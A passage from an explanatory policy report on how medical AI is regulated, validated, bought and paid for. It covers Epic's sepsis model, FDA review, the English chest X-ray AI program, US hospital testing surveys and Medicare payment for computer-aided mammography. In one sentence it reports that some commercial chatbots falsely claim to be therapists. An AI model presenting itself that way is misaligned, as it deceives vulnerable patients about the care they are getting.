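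These figures somewhat overstate the new version's accuracy. Epic advises against using its scores during a patient's first hour in the hospital if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the software caught 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the software look more accurate than it was.

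Alert thresholds did not transfer between hospitals either. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses, which is a strong reason to validate the tool at each hospital.

Outside researchers found the problem and Epic improved the product, but this took years. In August 2025, seven years after the first version's release, more than 100 health care organizations were still using it. In the invented example of 100 systems, a six-month check was worthwhile if unsafe systems would otherwise stay in use for more than 33 months. But the studies of Epic's product measured accuracy and alerts, not injuries, so it's unclear how much harm, if any, the first version did.

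### A sepsis alarm that went through the FDA

The FDA's current guidance lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, so in the agency's view the exemption does not cover it. Nevertheless, all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues were using Epic's scores to trigger alerts.

Some competitors did apply for FDA authorization. The FDA authorized the first AI diagnostic for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024. Another company, Bayesian Health, filed a 510(k) for its sepsis software on March 6, 2025, and the FDA cleared it on April 30, 2026. Clearance took 420 days, about two and a half times the median for Traditional 510(k)s in that quarter. Company officials call the software the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

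Bayesian's software grew out of TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University. A prospective study at several hospitals linked TREWS to lower mortality from sepsis and faster antibiotics, but it did not assign patients to the software at random. The study came out in 2022, years before Bayesian applied to the FDA, so it doesn't show that FDA review improved the product. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial of alerts based on Epic's first version in a Cleveland emergency department and found that patients got antibiotics sooner with the alerts.

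Hospitals were already using Bayesian's software during the review. In September 2025, seven months before clearance, Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that 13 of its hospitals were using the software and that it would expand that use. The cleared version may differ from the one those hospitals had, but the 420 days still don't measure how long patients waited for this kind of software.

### How fast has unreviewed AI spread?

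In a survey of 2,174 US hospitals between April and September 2024, 31.5% said they were using generative AI within their electronic health record, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* points out that more than half would have it by late 2025 if they all kept to their plans. Hospitals that used Epic's records system were more likely to have adopted it. Those with the most thorough procedures for evaluating AI tended to be more cautious, so many early adopters may have been less able to spot a bad product.

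Note-taking tools have spread quickly in some large medical groups. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney and colleagues, 2025) reported that 7,260 doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California used one in about 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks.

Mistakes in AI-drafted notes can be hard to spot because a false sentence looks like any other. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested an OpenAI speech recognition system that developers have also used in medical products, and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They ran the tests in 2023, and many of the recordings were of people with a language disorder, so the figure is a poor guide to current products in ordinary visits. A doctor can correct the draft only if they remember the conversation well enough to notice what is wrong.

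Patients also consult chatbots directly. A researcher told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of the large language model users in one study had used one for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists (MedTech Dive). Nobody is required to report bad outcomes from these conversations to the FDA.

### Does caution slow AI down or redirect it?

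Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Companies may release new models every few months, but hospitals and similar organizations change only as fast as their staff, habits and rules. They say the FDA's supervision of medical devices is one reason for the slow spread. They use Epic's sepsis model to show why caution is reasonable, since software that does well in its developer's tests may do far worse in a hospital.

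The Epic model fits poorly with the argument that caution slows medical AI, because it reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had shown how poorly it worked. The hospitals already had Epic's record software, so they could turn on the model without choosing a new supplier. Caution seems to slow AI much less when the AI is part of a product the hospital already uses.

Generative AI fits their argument better, at least for regulated uses. About a third of hospitals had it in their record systems in 2024, but two years later the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works with device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." Until the FDA clarifies what it will require, the tools' makers are concentrating on administrative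 work and on following up established guidelines.

Caution appears to slow the uses that need authorization and push companies towards those that don't. This can be a good result, because a mistake in a draft note is usually less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis, and companies learn from the safer task first. Few unreviewed products act on patients without a clinician in between, though Utah allows an AI system to renew some prescriptions. Problems arise when people use a product for something other than its stated purpose. If a doctor asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, a wrong answer can do as much harm as the same answer from a diagnostic device, but only the device has to pass review.

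In response to reports of fast uptake, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates how much people use AI. They cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The same caution applies to the hospital figures, since a hospital could count as a user even if only a few of its doctors had tried the software. At Permanente, 2.5 million visits among 7,260 doctors comes to about 350 visits per doctor in more than a year, a number that a busy doctor might see in a month. Some of those doctors had started late, so this average understates how often regular users used the tool, but it was clearly not yet part of most visits. Low use is less helpful for judging safety, because sepsis alerts take up very little of a hospital's working hours and a bad one can still affect whether a patient gets antibiotics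 in time.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The agency stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper did not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

One idea is to sort products by what the software does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: only providing information, directing someone else's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A tool that summarizes a patient's history would need less evidence than one that adjusts an insulin dose by itself.

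Testing is difficult because users can type almost anything into a generative AI product, and it may answer the same question differently each time. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modeled on how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety. The company would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside clinicians or having it talk to actors playing patients. Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how companies should set the pass mark, which they would need to know before choosing tests.

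Many products would also depend on another company's language model, and the device maker may not know how that model works. The FDA suggests that developers of such models could voluntarily send the agency confidential information, which its reviewers could consult when a device maker applies.

The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful products to patients sooner, but it would work only if the monitoring caught the bad ones, and wrong predictions rarely show up in the FDA's injury reports. Lenz says the FDA has long claimed it could accept this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to in practice.

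A pilot program called TEMPO already allows something similar by letting participating companies collect data from real use without first getting authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA has also given breakthrough designations to several generative AI products, but in September 2026 a government spokesperson confirmed that the agency had not yet authorized any.

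The FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include issuing draft guidance on generative AI and finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). If the generative AI draft appears at the end of that fiscal year and takes at least as long to finalize as the guidance on managing AI devices, companies won't have final guidance on generative AI before mid-2029.

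## What do hospitals check when they buy AI, and how long does it take?

A hospital can test an AI system on its own patients whether or not the FDA has reviewed it. For a product exempt from FDA review, this may be the only test run by anyone other than the seller. But most of the work of buying AI isn't testing, and a purchase can take a year or more without anyone learning whether the product is safe.

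### The steps of a purchase

The table follows the invented head-scan software through a typical purchase. The order varies, and hospitals often do several steps at once.

| Step | What staff do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical need | Ask whether urgent scans wait too long here | A product that would make no difference |
| Security and privacy | Examine how the software stores and sends patient data | Ways for data to leak or attackers to get in |
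| Integration | Connect it to the image archive, the radiologists' worklist and the patient records | Lost scans, or alerts attached to the wrong patient |
| Local validation | Run it on the hospital's own scans with the alerts off | Missed bleeds and false alarms |
| Contract | Agree on price, support and who pays for harm | Little about the product itself |
| Training | Teach staff what an alert means, and what its absence doesn't mean | Ways that staff might misuse it |
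| Monitoring | Keep comparing its alerts with the radiologists' findings | A loss of accuracy after installation |

Only local validation and monitoring measure how often the software is wrong on the hospital's patients. Integration can also expose dangerous faults, but these are easier to find because anyone can compare the number of scans sent with the number of results returned. Security review addresses separate risks, such as an attacker using the software to shut down the image archive, which could happen even if the software finds every bleed.

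Contract negotiation mostly adds delay, but a hospital can use it to make later checks possible, for instance by demanding accuracy figures for each new version. Asking whether there is a clinical need takes very little time and can save a lot. If radiologists already read every urgent head scan within ten minutes, even perfect triage software can do little good.

### The English chest imaging program

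The most closely studied purchase of medical AI took place in England, where local bodies called trusts run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. In mid-2023 NHS England, the service's national leadership, set up a £21 million fund to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts. The trusts bought the software in 12 regional groups called imaging networks. NHS England wanted quicker diagnosis, especially of lung cancer, and expected hospitals to start using the software in December 2023.

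*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed the purchases from March to September 2024. It covered ten of the 12 networks and looked closely at three, with two trusts in each. It draws on interviews with 51 people, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. One of the two missing networks had joined late, and the other was having too much trouble with its project to take part, so the study may understate the difficulties.

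Suppliers first had to get onto a national list by showing that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. Each network then received four to nine bids, and a panel of radiologists, IT staff and others scored them. Quality made up 40 to 80% of the score and price 20 to 50%, according to a fuller report on the same research, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). Of the 16 companies that bid, one won six of the ten networks and another won three. The remaining network had not yet chosen.

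The panels judged the products mostly from written documents, though some networks also asked suppliers for presentations. Panel members complained of too much technical material, and some doubted that they could tell the bids apart. Panel members suggested having suppliers demonstrate their tools on local imaging systems. Once a network had chosen a tool, all its trusts had to use it, so a trust that got poor results in its own tests could not simply switch to the runner-up.

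Networks were due to sign contracts by November 2023. The three that the researchers studied closely were four to ten months late.

| Network | Contract signed | Delay | Software in clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 months | September to December 2024 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 months | July to December 2024 |
| C | September 2024 | 10 months | January 2025 |

Network C signed last but took only about four months to go from contract to use, while network A took six to nine. C's trusts may have used the time before signing to prepare.

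Across the whole program, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. The other 23 were still not using it 18 months after it was due to go into service. Some have since started using it. Harrison.ai, which petitioned the FDA for an exemption, supplies six of the networks. It says in *From Pilot to National Infrastructure* that all its sites in the program are now live.

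### Safety checks or friction?

Ramsay and colleagues name many causes of delay but rarely say how long each one lasted, so we can sort the causes but can't calculate what share of the time went on safety.

Some of the work could have protected patients. Trusts ran the software on stored images, and some then ran it in "shadow mode", on new scans without letting the results affect care. Safety staff listed what might go wrong. At one site, they noted that untrained staff could have used the AI, because the hospital did not control access to its imaging system by individual user. The hospital decided to keep a formal log of who had completed the training. Staff recognized that a log would be much less reliable in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often.

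Much of the remaining delay came from disputes, paperwork and staffing. Losing bidders disputed the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. Networks had no authority to sign for their trusts, so in some networks each trust completed its own contract, which added several weeks. Many trusts accepted safety and privacy paperwork only on their own forms, so staff had to supply the same information again. Some trusts had no project manager, so radiologists and IT staff ran the project on top of their normal work during a busy winter.

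Committees that seldom met also delayed some approvals. If a committee meets every two months, a finished form waits a month on average before anyone discusses it. Four such committees in a row add four months, even if each discussion takes half an hour. One trust avoided the wait by having its clinical safety officer join a project meeting and assess the hazards there, so the same check took much less time.

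Integration is harder to classify. IT staff often had to repeat it at each trust because the trusts had different imaging systems. This was slow, but a connection that works at one hospital may lose scans at another, so repeating the work has some safety value, unlike copying the same answers onto a second form.

Ramsay and colleagues do not describe any trust that rejected its network's tool after testing it. They studied only six trusts closely, and the tools there had already passed regulatory review and competitive bidding. The local checks may well have made hospitals use the software more carefully, but there is little sign that the checks kept out an unsafe product.

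### Did the software help patients?

The first phase of the research ended before most trusts had used the software, so the researchers could not measure its benefits. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), by three of the researchers, reports the results of the second phase. The hospitals used AI to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue for human readers. Where the researchers could measure it, the software prioritised about 90% of the images highly suspicious for cancer, and hospitals were more likely to report on images of suspected cancer within 24 hours than on less urgent ones. But some trusts followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the researchers could not say why.

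Costs were lower and health outcomes better than in the period just before the software was introduced. However, the researchers called the health gain "negligible", and the trusts' records of installation spending had notable gaps. A before-and-after comparison can also attribute the effects of other changes to AI. The first-phase report had already warned that some networks were cutting their backlogs by other means before the AI went live. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. A hospital's finance office is better placed than its radiologists to spot that risk.

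A randomized trial provides clearer evidence on prioritization. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays from five trusts, all requested by family doctors. The researchers switched prioritization on or off at random from day to day. According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, prioritization cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. Patients then waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way. Those with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

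The long waits came after the report, for appointments, scans and specialist meetings. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for these patients. The AI's findings were available in both groups, so the trial does not show whether the software helps radiologists notice cancers they would have missed. Accuracy testing could not have revealed that a faster report made so little difference, but asking where patients wait, the cheapest step in the purchase, might have done so.

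In 2026 the UK government decided to spend another £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology "proven" but mentions neither the evaluation nor the trial. It cites "early data" in which radiologists take an average of four days to analyze scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously", which may compare all scans with the hardest ones. Even if the comparison is fair, it only covers reporting time, and in the trial faster reporting did not lead to earlier diagnosis.

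So the government's public case for the rollout did not rely on the evaluation. Officials may have considered it in private, and parts of it would have encouraged them, since staff liked the tools and the costs were modest. But the researchers also found that many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the software's effects, and that this didn't seem to affect which sites NHS England funded. A trust that can't link its X-ray results to later cancer diagnoses will struggle to notice if the software starts missing cancers.

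### What US hospitals say they test

Evidence on US hospitals comes mainly from an annual American Hospital Association survey, which about half of hospitals answer. The survey covers "predictive AI", meaning models that estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Some of these models are simple statistical formulas.

In 2023, 61% of hospitals that used such models tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44% tested them for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients (MedTech Dive). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported 2024 figures of 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the increase comes from a change in what the researchers counted.

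Hospitals in the survey report whether they have evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. The 82% includes every hospital that evaluated at least a few. The 61% apparently includes only those that evaluated most or all, because it nearly matches the figure for that group in 2023 from Chang and colleagues, whose figures allow a fair comparison.

| What counted | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
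|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested most or all models | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few | 80% | 82% | 73% | 74% |

Hospitals that already did some testing became more thorough, but hardly any others started. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 survey, 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias, partly because it includes hospitals whose models were not built into the electronic health record. For most of their models, 47% of hospitals did all three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation) and 33% did none.

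A reported evaluation may have been limited. The survey has no questions about how many patients it covered or what the hospital did about the results. It accepts data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital can answer yes because a large hospital in the same chain tested the model on very different patients. The respondent is usually the chief information officer, who may not know what each department has done. In 2024, 15% said they didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and only about 3% said nobody had. Hospitals might also overstate how much testing they do, according to the paper that reported the 2023 figures.

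The newest results come from the 2025 survey, which Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analyzed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI. The previous year's survey asked only about generative AI tools built into the electronic health record, and use of those roughly doubled in a year, from 32% to 61% of hospitals. The analysis covered what hospitals use and where they get it, but not whether they test it.

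### How many cases does local validation need?

The 85 or so confirmed bleeds that a hospital needs to tell whether the head-scan software catches 80% of bleeds instead of 90% come from a standard formula, rounded up here:

n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital about an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The hospital should worry if the software misses 15 or more of the 86 bleeds, because software that really catches 90% would miss that many in only about one in 40 tests.

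How long this takes depends on the hospital. In the table, a bleed appears on 2% of scans at the two smaller hospitals and on 5% at the trauma center.

| Hospital | Head scans a year | Bleeds a year | Time to collect 86 bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rural | 1,000 | 20 | 4.3 years |
| Community | 3,000 | 60 | 17 months |
| Trauma center | 15,000 | 750 | 6 weeks |

The rural hospital would probably have replaced the software before it finished the test. If it doesn't trust the company's 90% figure and wants to compare two periods of its own, it needs about 200 bleeds in each. It can save time by running the software on stored scans from earlier years, but the old scans won't help if it has just bought a new scanner.

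False alarms are much quicker to measure, because most scans show no bleed. To find out whether the software wrongly flags 20% of normal scans rather than 10%, the hospital needs only 86 normal scans, which the community hospital would have in under two weeks. A short trial in shadow mode will therefore usually show whether the software raises enough false alarms to annoy radiologists, but not whether it misses bleeds.

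The problem is worse for lung cancer. In the English trial, doctors diagnosed cancer in 0.6% of cases, so a hospital would need more than 14,000 X-rays to collect 86 cancers. It would also have to wait for the diagnoses. Among patients with cancer whose X-rays both the AI and the radiologist had judged normal, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days (UCLH). A hospital that stopped tracking diagnoses after a month would record many of these missed cancers as correct all-clears.

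### The EHR vendor's advantage

Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% got at least some of it from their EHR vendor, according to Chang and colleagues. About half used models from other companies, and half used models they had developed themselves.

The EHR vendor already has a contract with the hospital, has been through its security review and has access to its data, while a new supplier has to start from the beginning. This advantage probably helped Epic's first sepsis model to spread. The steps that the EHR vendor can shorten or skip mostly don't test accuracy, so a long purchasing process favors its products whether or not they work well.

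Delays in buying and installing AI can lead a sensible hospital to choose the worse product. As an invented example, suppose the EHR vendor's sepsis model is ready in a month and then produces one unit of benefit a month. A rival's model has been better tested and produces 1.5 units a month, but takes 15 months to buy and install. After three years, the EHR vendor's model has produced 35 units and the rival's 31.5. The rival's model overtakes it only after 43 months, when the hospital may already be planning to replace whichever one it chose. If buying and installing the rival's model took six months, it would overtake after 16 months.

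Surveys can't show how often this happens, because they record the products that hospitals use and not the ones they turned down. Their findings on testing are mixed. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* noted that in 2023, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to report local tests than those that used models from their EHR vendor. But hospitals can choose a convenient product and still test it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used Epic, the leading EHR vendor, tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. Epic's customers are often large hospitals with the staff to run such tests.

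The EHR vendor's advantage also depends on the task. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients got it only from their EHR vendor, while 73% of those that used AI to help interpret medical images got it only from other sources. Among hospitals that used any generative AI, more got it from other companies (85%) than from their EHR vendor (61%), perhaps because a note-taking tool needs less data from the patient's record than a sepsis model. So the concern about convenient products applies mainly to software that works from patient records, much less to the imaging software that makes up most of the FDA's list.

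A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required health IT companies to give customers information about how they validated AI tools, including tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. This information could help a hospital see that a convenient product has weak evidence behind it, if someone there reads it before turning the product on.

### Large systems and independent hospitals

In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Both figures had risen by five or six points in a year, so the gap stayed about the same.

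Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 41% of independent hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of system hospitals. Multiplying each figure by the share of that group that used predictive AI gives a rough estimate for all hospitals in the group.

| | In a system | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI and test most of it | 65% | 15% |
| Use it without testing most of it | 21% | 22% |
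| Don't use it | 14% | 63% |

On these figures, patients at independent hospitals are about as likely as patients at hospitals in a system to be somewhere that uses mostly untested AI, and much less likely to be somewhere that uses tested AI. The figures probably overstate testing at hospitals in a system, because these hospitals may count tests done at other sites.

Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 survey, said that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and test them in-house, while those with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" (University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*). Size, money and the choice of records system explain some of the difference in AI use between hospitals that belong to a health system and those that don't. After adjusting for these factors, Richwine and colleagues found that system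 hospitals were still 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI in 2025, and 16 points more likely to use generative AI.

Very small rural hospitals were eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI. A tool that needs little integration is easier for them to install, but they may still have no one to test it.

### Sharing the work

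Hospitals could avoid repeating one another's checks. In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). Their first guidance, released that September, recommended that hospitals have policies on local validation and monitoring (ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*). The guidance is general, so each hospital still has to turn it into its own procedures.

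A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. According to Healthcare Dive, organizations qualify if they can show suitable governance, resources, policies and training. The certification covers the organization rather than the AI products it uses, so a small hospital gets no test results to rely on.

There is little evidence of uptake so far. The Joint Commission planned to offer the certification to more than 22,000 organizations (HIT Consultant (2025)). Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital system, became the first to earn it in July (*HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026)). That was only weeks after the launch, which is too early to judge eventual demand. Hackensack Meridian had also been refining its oversight of AI for years, so it was the kind of organization that needed help least.

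A common testing service would help more for the rural hospital that needs more than four years to collect enough bleeds to test a tool on. The English program moved toward this with one national list and one panel per network, although the trusts still did their own testing. It's unclear how many US hospitals use an outside service. In the 2024 survey question on who was accountable for evaluating AI, every answer option except "none of the above" was a person or committee inside the hospital or its system.

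Pooling cases from several hospitals makes testing faster but can hide poor performance at one of them. Six community hospitals with 60 bleeds a year each would together collect 86 in about three months, instead of the 17 months one would need alone. If the software caught 80% of bleeds at one hospital and 90% at the other five, the pooled figure would be about 88%, which would not raise concern. The service would therefore have to group results by factors likely to affect accuracy, such as scanner model, so that a small hospital could look up how the software performs on equipment like its own.

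## How does payment decide which AI is used?

A hospital that trusts an AI system still needs money for the license, installation and staff time. Insurers provide some of it, and Medicare matters most because private insurers often use its prices as a starting point. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, asks for evidence of benefit for some types of payment but asks for no information about the software for others.

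| Route | What the payer requires | Must patients benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each use | A billing code, a price, and a finding that the use is "reasonable and necessary" | Considered in the coverage decision, often on indirect evidence |
| Temporary Medicare add-on for inpatients | A new and costly technology that substantially improves care | Yes, but CMS has waived this for devices with a Breakthrough designation |
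| Payment included in a procedure or stay | Nothing about the software | No |
| The hospital's own budget | No payer is involved | Only if the hospital asks |

### What each payer asks

A fee for each use depends on three decisions. First, the American Medical Association issues a billing code. A permanent code requires published evidence that the service works, use by many doctors, and any FDA authorization the product needs. A temporary code, which ends in T, exists partly to track new services and requires much less. Second, an insurer decides whether to cover the service. Medicare mostly leaves this decision to regional contractors. Third, CMS sets a price based on what the service costs to provide.

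The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 15 codes for software that Medicare proposed to pay for separately in hospital outpatient departments in 2027. Twelve of the codes are temporary, including two for software that measures liver tissue on magnetic resonance scans, at a proposed $950.50 a use. Medicare can therefore set a high price for software before it has met the standard of evidence for a permanent code, though a Medicare contractor can still refuse the claim.

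The inpatient add-on supplements Medicare's fixed payment per stay for two or three years while a technology is new. One technology that currently qualifies, Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, is similar to the invented head-scan software. It flags urgent findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and a hospital can receive up to $137.53 for each case that uses it, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026). That is 65% of the average cost, so CMS must have put the cost at about $212. Even the full add-on therefore leaves the hospital to cover about $74. The hospital gets less, or nothing, if the patient's whole stay costs little more than the standard payment.

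Aidoc applied through an alternative pathway for Breakthrough devices, so it did not have to show that its software improved care. The main open question was whether the software cost enough to qualify. This is hard to determine for software sold by subscription, because the cost per case depends on how often hospitals use it. A $200,000 subscription costs $200 a case if a hospital uses it for 1,000 cases and $50 if it uses it for 4,000. CMS has discussed the problem since its 2021 rule and still asks for comments on it.

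When Medicare's payment for a scan or hospital stay includes the software, Medicare may never learn that the hospital used any. The hospital pays for the software and keeps any savings.

Hospitals also pay for note-taking tools from their own budgets, but these tools can raise what insurers pay. Medicare pays roughly $40 more for an established patient's office visit at the fourth level of complexity than at the third. If fuller notes justify the higher level in 5% of a doctor's 3,000 visits a year, the practice earns an extra $6,000. That may cover the subscription, without any insurer checking whether the tool makes mistakes. Some of the extra billing, though perhaps not all, will be for work that doctors were already doing but not recording.

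### When does a tool pay for itself?

If a hospital uses a tool on *n* patients a year, its yearly gain is

n(p − c) − F

where *p* is the payment for each use, *c* the hospital's own cost for each use, and *F* the license fee. For a current price, take software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries on CT scans. Medicare set the outpatient price at $950.50 for 2026, according to the American College of Cardiology, in ACC's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025), and CMS proposed the same price for 2027. Suppose that the license costs $180,000 a year, that each use takes $50 of staff time, and that every insurer pays Medicare's price. (The license fee and staff cost are invented.)

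| Patients a year | Gain or loss with the fee | Gain or loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$89,950 | −$185,000 |
| 200 | +$100 | −$190,000 |
| 500 | +$270,250 | −$205,000 |
| 1,000 | +$720,500 | −$230,000 |

With the fee, the hospital breaks even at 200 patients and gains about $900 from each additional patient. Without it, every patient adds to the loss, and at 500 patients the software would have to save the hospital $410 per patient in some other way to break even. The size of the fee matters as much as whether there is one. At $250.50, the proposed 2027 rate for software that analyzes brain scans, the hospital would need 898 patients to break even.

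Patients usually owe 20% of Medicare's outpatient price, or about $190 for a plaque analysis, though supplementary insurance may cover their share.

The fee also gives the hospital little reason to pick the most accurate product, because one code covers every product that does the same job. If one company charges $700 per analysis and a more accurate rival charges $850, the hospital keeps $250.50 with the first and $100.50 with the second.

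Scan volume matters even without a fee. Suppose the head-scan software costs $60,000 a year and saves $5 of staff time per scan. The trauma center, with 15,000 scans, gains $15,000. The community hospital, with 3,000, loses $45,000, and the rural hospital, with 1,000, loses $55,000. The rural hospital may have the strongest medical reason to use the software if it has no radiologist there at night, but that benefit doesn't appear in its accounts.

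### How payment spread computer-aided mammography

Medicare has already paid for one kind of image-reading software nationwide. In June 1998 the FDA gave premarket approval to R2 Technology's ImageChecker, which analyzed mammograms and marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. This approach is called computer-aided detection (CAD).

Early results were promising. In a 2001 study of 12,860 mammograms at one practice, Freer and Ulissey had radiologists read each mammogram alone and then check the software's marks. The radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and eight more with the marks. But they knew they would look again, so they may have taken less care the first time, and the study had no comparison group working without CAD.

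In December 2000, without waiting for larger studies, Congress passed a law that had Medicare pay an extra $15 for each mammogram read with computer-aided detection (CAD), starting in April 2001. A center that read 10,000 mammograms a year with CAD would have received an extra $150,000, and checking the software's marks took little extra time. Among Medicare patients in one group of regions, the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. By 2016, about 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had CAD.

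The first large study appeared after most of this growth had happened. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms that 222,135 women had at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities installed CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results after installation with their earlier results and with those of the other 36.

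At those seven, the share of healthy women who got a clear result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could easily have been chance, and overall accuracy fell.

The seven facilities were a small sample, and their radiologists were new to the software and mostly read film. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) addressed much of this in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The mammograms were from 2003 to 2009 and were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

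| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The study was not randomized, so the two groups of women may have differed. But 107 of the radiologists had read mammograms both with and without the software, and they found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Some of them may have looked less carefully when the software marked nothing.

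Computer-aided detection (CAD) can do better as a replacement for a second reader. In a British trial of 31,057 women, one reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it found 87.7%. Using CAD this way could save a health service the cost of the second reader. Most American mammograms already had only one reader, so CAD offered no such saving for them.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) passed the FDA's hardest test, met hospitals' purchasing requirements and Medicare's payment rules, and was in general use before anyone showed that it helped. Payment was probably the main reason it spread so fast, though the evidence for this is mostly timing. Radiologists also feared lawsuits over missed cancers, so a program that offered a second look would have appealed to them even without the payment.

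The separate fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) lasted until the end of 2016, almost ten years after the study by Fenton and colleagues. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year. Since January 2017, the billing codes for mammography have included CAD whenever a radiologist uses it, with no extra payment. Radiologists could keep using the software, but insurance claims no longer show who does.

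Newer AI for mammograms falls under the same codes, so American radiologists get no fee for using it, although they once got one for the older software, which didn't help. The newer AI may help, and the evidence for it is better, including a large Swedish randomized trial published in 2026. RadNet, a chain of imaging centers, instead offers patients an AI reading for $40 out of pocket.

### Why a fee did not do the same for eye screening

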